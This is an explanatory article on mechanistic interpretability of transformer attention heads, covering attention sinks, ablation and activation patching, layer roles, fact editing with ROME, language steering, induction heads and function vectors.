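# Attention heads in language models: what mechanistic explanations say, and whether they predict or control behaviour

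## What an attention head is and how its role is tested

A language model is a program that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Almost all current models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one place in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, have assigned roles to many single heads, such as continuing a repeated phrase or finding a fact in a long document. The evidence for these roles varies in strength. Plotting what a head attends to takes seconds, but the plot is easy to over-interpret. Interfering with the head and observing how the model's output changes takes more work and supports stronger claims, though often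 not as strong as a first reading suggests.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so "happiness" might become "happi" and "ness". For each token it looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds a result back to it, but the stream itself does no computing.

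A layer has two parts. Its attention heads work side by side and bring in information from other positions. Then a feed-forward block, usually abbreviated MLP, transforms the vector at each position without reference to the others. If x is the residual stream going into a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps:

x′ = x + (sum of the outputs of the layer's heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

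Since every step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and MLPs added at that position. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that this property lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from single components. However, a head in layer 5 also changes the input to the heads in layer 6, so part of its effect on the prediction comes through other components.

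The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all, and the 405-billion-parameter version has 16,128 (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). Among a thousand heads, a few will look special on any small set of prompts by chance.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

At each position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A good match gives a high score. The scores become attention weights, and the head takes the average of the value vectors under those weights:

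softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights at each position are positive and sum to 1. A mask stops each position from attending to later tokens. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the weighted average of the values to the right size to add to the residual stream.

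Elhage and colleagues observe that this computation has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Two heads can attend to the same name in a sentence and have identical attention plots, even though one raises the probability that the model repeats the name and the other lowers it.

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose a head at the end of a three-token text has scores, after the division by √d, of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the total is 9.39, and the weights come to about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Give each token an invented value vector of two numbers (with the output matrix already applied):

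| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.79 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| Second | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 6) | (0, 0.64) |
| Third | 0 | 0.11 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.32) |

The head writes the sum, (0.08, 0.96). The first token receives 79% of the attention but contributes almost nothing to this output. Setting its value vector to zero only changes the output to (0, 0.96). Setting the second token's value vector to zero removes about two thirds of the output, even though that token's attention weight is only 0.11. A token's attention weight therefore doesn't measure how much it influences the output.

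Deleting the first token from the text, however, makes the output jump to (0, 4.5), because the two remaining tokens, each with a score of 0, split the attention evenly. The first token's content was irrelevant, but the attention it received had reduced the weights on the other two.

Both halves of this example occur in real models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very high weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues also measured the length of the value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix. For the separator, higher weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to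 zero (−0.06). They proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. This is a better measure, but it still doesn't measure the effect on the output, because later layers may not use a long vector or may cancel it.

### Attention sinks

In models that generate text, the token with the large weight and the tiny value is usually the first one. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across it while trying to save memory on long texts. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to 5,158. When it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The paper calls these tokens attention sinks and attributes them to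 softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first tokens are visible from every later position.

Sinks dominate the attention plots of large models. Barbero and colleagues found that about 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and 78% in the largest Llama 3.1, give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. They also examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head does almost nothing unless the previous token is an apostrophe. The sink's short value vector seems to be general. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that it is a third to a tenth of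 the typical length in the same head, across all the models in the study.

For one kind of task, there is a proof that softmax causes attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a head must do nothing until a trigger appears. It shows that a one-layer softmax model can solve this task only by placing nearly all its attention on a fixed sink wherever there is no trigger. For deeper models, it proves only that at least one layer must do this at some position. Changing softmax also weakens the sink, as expected. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that a variant that lets the attention weights sum to less than 1 cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. But adding a dedicated sink does not always stop heads from using the first token as one. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the developers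 added a learnable sink, found that several heads still used the first token as a sink, and dropped the addition.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also exist because they limit how much the positions blend into one another over many layers. This fits the do-nothing account, since a head that writes almost nothing also mixes almost nothing. The model comes to depend on the sink. In a small model they trained with the opening marker always first, removing the marker raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

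Some sinks do affect the model's output, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those vectors to zero changed little. Others had value vectors of normal length and broadcast the same vector to every position, and removing their contribution did damage. The two kinds had similar attention patterns. This evidence doesn't show whether sinks in language models divide in the same way, but it is a good reason to check a sink's values before calling it harmless.

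Sinks also undermine the common shortcut of averaging attention over all heads and comparing words, because the first token takes so much of the weight that little is left for the others. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured these averages on prompts that forbade a model to use a certain word. On the hardest prompts, the averages were too similar to show whether the model had obeyed. The forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 when the model broke the rule and 0.012 when it obeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

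### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers questioned whether attention weights explain predictions before the work on sinks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that for trained text classifiers one can often find very different attention weights that give almost the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that the weights were only a noisy guide to what mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by explanation. They also found that the substitute weights did badly on a simple diagnostic test, and argued that the existence of such weights did not make the learned ones meaningless. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that most of this work concerned recurrent networks with a single attention mechanism.

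The numbers from that dispute hardly apply to a transformer with a thousand heads, but the requirement to test claims by intervening still does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) applies it to GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2 models by first confirming that the intervention moved 16–24% of the attention, then checking whether behaviour changed in the predicted direction.

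### Ablation

The simplest intervention is to switch a head off and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some set of texts. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why zero ablation is more disruptive. All components share one residual stream, so removing even an irrelevant head can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training, and they may then fail for reasons unrelated to the head's role. Using the average output keeps those inputs closer to normal. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant replacement that does the least harm. It finds constants much less harmful than zero or the mean, which implies that some of the importance attributed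 to heads in older measurements was damage from the replacement itself.

Some damage is likely whatever one removes. A fair test therefore compares the chosen heads with an equal number of random ones. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define a component set's necessity in this way:

necessity = (accuracy without a random matched set − accuracy without the chosen set) / normal accuracy

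If a model scores 90% when intact, 80% without random components and 35% without the chosen ones, the necessity of the chosen components is (80 − 35) / 90, or 0.5.

Li and Subramani applied this to circuits, connected sets of components supposed to carry out one task together. Across six tasks and five models, they selected circuits of heads and MLPs on one set of examples, then removed them and measured the damage on another set. For most circuits, removal did more damage than the random control. As a second control, they removed the circuit of a different task, which did about as much damage as removing the task's own. With one method of selecting components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit; with a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped less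 than the first method's circuits for different tasks.

Whole MLP blocks made up much of these circuits, so this result is not about heads alone. It does show that a random control is not enough to identify a head's role. If removing a head does more damage than removing random heads, the head matters. To show that it matters specifically for translation, for example, one also has to test whether removing it harms an unrelated task such as arithmetic.

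A null result is no easier to interpret. Some heads are inactive on one kind of text and active on another. One head in Llama 2 7B attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia prose but spreads its attention on computer code, so ablating it on prose would suggest that it does nothing. Some models also contain backup heads, which take over when the usual head is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, which would make the ablated head look less than a third as important as it was.

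So a well-controlled ablation supports the claim that a model relies on a head's output for certain inputs, but it doesn't show what that output contains.

### Activation patching

Patching shows more about what information a head carries than deleting its output does. The researcher replaces the head's output with the output that the same head produced on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence but overwrites one head's output with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", that head carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats this for every head of interest.

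The choice of the second prompt determines which components the experiment can identify. Patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests which components track the language, while patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" tests which ones select the fact to recall. Patching can't reveal components that respond only to what the two prompts share. A component that detects a question about a place, for example, does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its output changes nothing.

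The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activity from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the broken prompt into the working one tests whether the component is necessary. If a model needs two heads together, restoring either one alone achieves nothing, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If each head can do the job by itself, restoring one is enough, and breaking one has no effect. A researcher who swaps in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism. Even when a component late in the model restores the answer, it may only be passing on what earlier components computed.

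*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions about the same model can depend on how the prompt is corrupted and how the change is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the prompts in the experiment. Copying a head's state between prompts on unrelated topics is a harder test of whether its output means the same thing in every context.

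### Probes and vocabulary readings

Two other methods observe the model without changing its activity. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. For example, one might record a head's output on a thousand true and a thousand false statements, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that something in the output differs between true and false statements, but the difference may not be truth. If the false statements happen to be longer, or to contain "not" more often, the probe can succeed by detecting that instead. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which could be present in the residual stream without affecting any later component.

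The other method, usually called the logit lens, translates a head's output into words. The unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into vocabulary scores, and it can also be applied to the vector that a single head writes. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists this technique. If the top-scoring words for a head are "France", "Brazil" and "Kenya", it is reasonable to guess that the head's role involves countries. Many heads yield no sensible list but may still have a role, since their output may matter only as input to later heads, in a form that has little to do with words. A sensible list can mislead if later layers cancel the head's contribution.

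Such a guess is much stronger when an intervention supports it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe work by Basile and colleagues, who labelled heads by the vocabulary directions that best accounted for their outputs. Ablating the heads labelled "country" made a model worse at geography questions but left its accuracy on other categories intact. The circuits in Li and Subramani's study mostly failed this comparison across tasks.

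### Prediction and control

An explanation of a head can pass all of these tests on the prompts that suggested it and still be of little use. Two further requirements are stricter.

The first test is whether someone who knows the head's role, or can measure its activity, can predict what the model will do on inputs that were not used to find the head. The prediction has to be more accurate than a guess based on the prompt alone, or on how often the model usually gets such things right. New wording and new subject matter make the test harder and more informative than fresh examples from the same template. A prediction about the head is also easily mistaken for one about the model. Gemma's apostrophe head will very probably respond to the next apostrophe, but knowing this is not enough to predict what Gemma will write after it. Similarly, ablation on held-out examples predicts how a damaged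 model behaves, and the intact model may behave differently.

Control means specifying a change in behaviour beforehand and then producing it by scaling or replacing the head's output or by redirecting its attention. The same alteration to random heads should have clearly less effect, and the model should keep its other abilities. If ablating a head stops a model from placing the Colosseum in Rome, this shows that the model depended on that head, but it doesn't show control. Control would require making the model answer "Paris" on demand while it still places other landmarks correctly and writes normal sentences.

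A head can be useful for predicting a model's behaviour but not for controlling it, or the reverse. A probe on the head's output may predict errors well even though altering the head does nothing to prevent them. A large enough change to a head may alter the model's tone even if no one can predict what tone it will take on the next prompt.

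## What early, middle and late layers do

In a common account of language models, early layers combine tokens into words and names, middle layers determine the text's meaning and the task, and late layers select the next token. If this account is right, a head's depth is a clue to its role, and someone who wants to change a behaviour knows roughly which layers to alter.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed a more detailed version with four stages, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the first stage, detokenization, heads give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do, and one head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B carries information from the earlier fragments of a four-token word to its last fragment. In the second stage, feature engineering, probes find more and more information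 about meaning, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction. That progress starts about halfway through the model, in the third stage, prediction ensembling. Many MLP neurons in this stage raise the probability of certain next tokens, and such neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model. In the final stage, residual sharpening, which covers the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of certain tokens outnumber those that raise it.

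Most of this evidence comes from observing intact models. Removing or rearranging whole layers is a harder test.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Deleting a single layer usually doesn't ruin the output, because the residual stream carries on past the missing layer unchanged. So not every layer depends on a finished result from the layer below. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other one barely raised perplexity.

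Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and, in separate runs, swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered model's top prediction matched the intact model's 72–95% of the time, a range that covers both interventions. The first layer was an exception, because deleting or moving it made the models spread probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting.

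Agreement on single tokens can understate the damage. If a model still picks the same token 95% of the time and the changes are independent, a 50-token answer stays the same only about 8% of the time.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes and scored the results on benchmarks. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they left the outer layers alone and altered a block in the middle. Running the block in random order did the least harm, followed in order by reversing it, running all its layers side by side on the same input and averaging the results, and skipping it. Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre one did by far the most harm. So the middle layers can still work in the wrong order, but one can't replace the others. Scores on mathematics and abstract reasoning fell most under nearly all these changes, which suggests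 that the order of layers matters more when a problem has steps.

Repetition gives a similar picture. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, ran a block of middle layers six times instead of once, and average accuracy over 16 tasks fell by 17.7 points to 37.9%. Their explanation is that training fitted the later layers to the result of a single pass. If one pass turns the vector x into g(x), further full passes carry it beyond the range that the later layers can use. They therefore took K smaller steps:

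x ← (1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) g(x)

With two such steps, repeating four middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B raised average accuracy by 0.55 points. Repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

The gains from repetition are small and may not last as models grow. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to pretrained Qwen models and trained them further. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the looped models did no better than the same models given the same training without a loop.

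### Whether models use all their depth

A layer can be safe to delete because it does little, or because other layers do similar work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked at how layers depend on one another. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems, they skipped one layer and measured the change in what each later layer added to the residual stream:

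relative change = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the later layer's normal contribution, Δ′ is its contribution after the skip, and the bars denote vector length. The researchers kept the largest value over all positions and prompts so a rare but strong dependence would still show up.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions far more than skipping one in the second half. When layers were skipped only at earlier positions in the text, those in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. Yet these late layers mattered as much as the early ones for the prediction at their own position. This is the best causal support for the last part of the common account. It also suggests that what a head in the second half writes at one token mostly affects the prediction at that token, with little effect on later ones.

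Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems draw on later layers. They used 20 questions from each difficulty level of a mathematics benchmark, and 20 questions for each number of facts the model had to chain together. The average depth of the influential layers did not rise with difficulty in either case. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached the same conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on tasks from common-sense completion to competition mathematics.

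In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) partly disagree with the earlier comparisons, which they argue defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. They tested models on short family stories with a one-token answer. In the simplest, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The stories chained 2 to 10 relations, with 100 stories for each length. In some larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers sooner for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

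Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story and used patching to trace it through the layers. In longer stories, information about the relation began to spread to other positions at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token earlier, but not when the stories used more varied relations. Each setting had at most 30 stories. They report limited evidence that pretrained models use more layers for harder problems. The evidence was clearer after they trained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. In those models, accuracy rose at later layers for long chains than for short ones, but the training also destroyed their general ability to predict text. The architecture therefore allows deeper processing of harder problems, even if ordinary training produces little of it.

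Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, suggest why single middle layers matter so little. They measured the angle by which each layer of Pythia-410M turns the residual stream. The first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle, while the middle layers turned it by small, similar amounts for 99.6% of tokens. The exceptions were mostly the first tokens of documents, the usual attention sinks, which stopped changing early. They also estimated, from about 200 data points across models of different sizes, that the part of the prediction loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to depth, with an exponent of −1.2 (± 0.3).

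Liu and colleagues infer that most layers act as an ensemble. Each layer makes a similar correction with its own error, and the errors partly cancel. This would explain why deleting one layer does little harm. It may also explain why copies of the centre layer did so badly in the experiments of Sun and colleagues, because the copies all make the same error and the errors don't cancel. But these results are averages over ordinary text, and they can hide a minority of tokens, such as those in a calculation, that depend on particular layers in a particular order.

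### Where a fact appears to be stored and where to edit it

If many layers can do similar work, finding the layer that does a job may not show where best to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts stored in a model.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. The researcher first adds random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original output of a few neighbouring MLPs at one position and records how much of the lost probability returns. The fact appears to be stored where the recovery is largest.

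Such traces had motivated ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine of the model's 28 layers. With p as the probability of the new answer, they scored each edit by the share of the possible increase it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

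The strength of the trace barely predicted whether an edit would succeed, although edits would be expected to work best at the layers where the trace is strongest. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

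ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result did not depend on ROME. Across several editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Inserting a new fact may be a poor test of where the old one is stored, so Hase and colleagues also tried other goals, including erasing the stored fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped noticeably with only one goal, making the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, and it added only about 3 points there. That goal closely copies the tracing procedure and has little practical use.

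Another reply is that tracing finds where information about a fact is present while the model runs, whereas an edit only needs a place from which it can override that information. Hase and colleagues favour this reading, under which traces can be accurate without showing which layer to edit. Tracing did help with choosing a token. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

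They also suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. They found this hard to reconcile with the belief that rearranging layers badly damages a model. The later swapping experiments reduce this conflict, at least for neighbouring middle layers.

The study covers short English facts and MLPs in two fairly small models, so it doesn't show that locating an attention head is useless for control. But it does expose a weakness in how researchers often confirm that they have found the right component, which is to change it and see whether behaviour changes as expected. ROME edits to almost any other layer would have passed the same check.

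### Steering the output language at every depth

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested the same kind of intervention at every layer of six models and at selected layers of a seventh, with model sizes from about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, Srivastav compared the residual stream on parallel sentences in two languages, found a direction that separated them, and added a multiple of that direction while the model wrote. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering strongly towards Chinese made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% when a random vector of the same size was added.

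The layers that worked best depended on the languages and on the direction of the change, even within this one 24-layer model:

| Change of language | Where steering worked best |
|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Layers 17–23 |
| Chinese to English | A broad range of layers |
| English to Spanish | Layers 5–7 and 17–21 |
| Spanish to English | Mostly middle layers |

The patterns differed in other models. In every model where Srivastav compared the two directions across the full depth, more settings succeeded in shifting output towards English than away from it. An output counted as a success if it was mostly in the target language, without heavy repetition. Across the sweep for Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs succeeded towards English and 6.6% towards Chinese.

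Removing the language direction gave different results across layers from adding to it. When Qwen 3.5-2B was writing Chinese, removing the direction at early and middle layers changed almost nothing, while removing it at layer 24 cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. Adding a push towards English at layer 18, however, cut the share to 0.3%. A researcher relying only on ablation would have picked the last layer, where strong steering is especially likely to produce repetitive text.

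Strong steering eventually damaged the text in all 20 combinations of model and direction that Srivastav examined at full depth. The damage typically began about three quarters of the way up the model, or around layer 24 of 32. Output became repetitive, and token variety fell in 19 of the 20 cases. The final layer was clearly worse than the others in only 12 cases. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the best layers for switching to Chinese lie largely inside this fragile region, so steering strength matters as much as the choice of layer.

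On 200 school science questions, the same model scored 92% without steering. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese in 98% of cases and lowered accuracy to 80.5%, mostly because some outputs contained no valid final answer. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. When simply told to use Chinese, the model scored 85.5% but reasoned in Chinese in only 70.5% of its responses.

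### Averages without clear boundaries

Several parts of the common account hold on average in these tests. The first layer differs from the rest, early heads attend more to nearby tokens, and most layers in the second half refine the prediction at the current token. But methods for locating where one stage ends can disagree widely. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of finding the point where a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. For Qwen2.5-14B on common-sense questions, the three methods put it at 58%, 85% and 96% of the model's depth. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, two of the methods differed by 22 layers out of 28.

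Training also moves the boundary. In the family stories, the answer words usually became readable about two thirds of the way up the layers, but earlier in Phi-4 and later in the Qwen2.5 models. Training all the weights on the task made the answer words readable much earlier. The last layers don't always improve the answer. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy under the logit lens was as high as 50% at intermediate layers but only 10% at the end, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt lacked the format this model was trained on.

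Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and say that several stages can run at once. A head's depth is therefore a reasonable basis for a first guess about its role, but two heads in the same layer can do unrelated jobs, and finding out what each one does requires testing the heads themselves.

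## Induction heads and learning from examples in the prompt

The heads that let a model learn from its prompt are among the most thoroughly tested. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model will usually answer "Cairo", although the prompt never states the task. This is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from the prompt while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning from worked examples, as here, is also called few-shot learning.

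Two kinds of attention head could explain how models learn from examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot learning. Induction heads continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and function vector heads carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. For several years, researchers attributed this ability mostly to induction heads. Later experiments suggest that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads, and that researchers reached the earlier conclusion partly because they measured a different ability.

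### How two heads continue a pattern

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley", and some sentences later the word "Mrs" comes up again. If each word is one token, the model faces the pattern A B … A and should consider B. Two heads in different layers do this together:

1. At the first "Dursley", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before. This is a previous-token head.
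2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches any position preceded by "Mrs". The key at "Dursley" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy the attended token, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

The rule works for any A and B, so an induction head can continue a sequence that never occurred in training. The mechanism needs two layers because the key at "Dursley" has to contain information about "Mrs", and only an earlier head can put it there. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position to the second one, and the induction head then attends to the token after the first "Mrs".

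To find induction heads, researchers feed a model N random tokens twice in a row. Random tokens prevent a head from relying on familiar phrases. The induction score is the average attention that tokens in the second copy give to whatever followed them in the first. In the version used by Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*:

score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

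Here a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. For the sequence A B C D A B C D, N is 4, and the formula averages three weights: from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) report in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98.

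The attention score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to, but many later studies identify induction heads by this score alone.

### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

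token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats and averaged over many texts. If the loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th, the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th.

In every model with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Changes in single predictions also fit the mechanism. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until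 then. The mechanism correctly predicts this new mistake as well as the improvement, which makes it more credible than if it predicted only improvements.

Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, but both could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement they had lacked, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. The researchers also ablated heads in small models. In those without MLPs, almost all of the difference in loss between early and late tokens came from induction heads.

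The paper had no ablations for its full-scale models, so it relied on correlations and on examples of heads that do more than literal copying. One head in a 13-billion-parameter model scored high on random sequences, but it also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on the categories of the two words. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same categories. The paper rates its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models but only correlational for large ones. It also gives a rival explanation, that models learn at this point in training to combine layers in general, so many mechanisms appear at once.

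In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) later gave a theoretical explanation for part of when induction heads form during training. They found that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

Crosbie and Shutova tested the claim on few-shot tasks in larger models. In one task, the model had to decide whether four letters repeat a pair, as in "X H X H", and answer with the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored 91.3%. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this to 59.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while ablating random heads in the same layers cut it only to 85.9%. They then kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens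 similar to the current one. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the drop came from losing this attention pattern.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. They took prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and kept those the model answered correctly. For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over these prompts. Because every prompt asks about a different word, averaging largely removes the information specific to each answer and keeps what the prompts have in common.

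They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and "early" with "down". The model can no longer infer the task reliably and becomes less likely to answer the final question correctly. While it processed such a prompt, they replaced one head's output with that head's average from the intact prompts:

function vector score = p(correct answer with the average inserted) − p(correct answer without it)

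If the insertion raises the probability of the right antonym from 0.10 to 0.35, the head scores 0.25 on that prompt. Its final score is the mean over many prompts and tasks. The method is activation patching, except that the inserted output is an average over many runs.

In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten with the highest scores and added up their average outputs for a task to get the task's function vector. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, and tested the model on prompts with shuffled examples or no examples. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions the model can answer when given ten correct examples.

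| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
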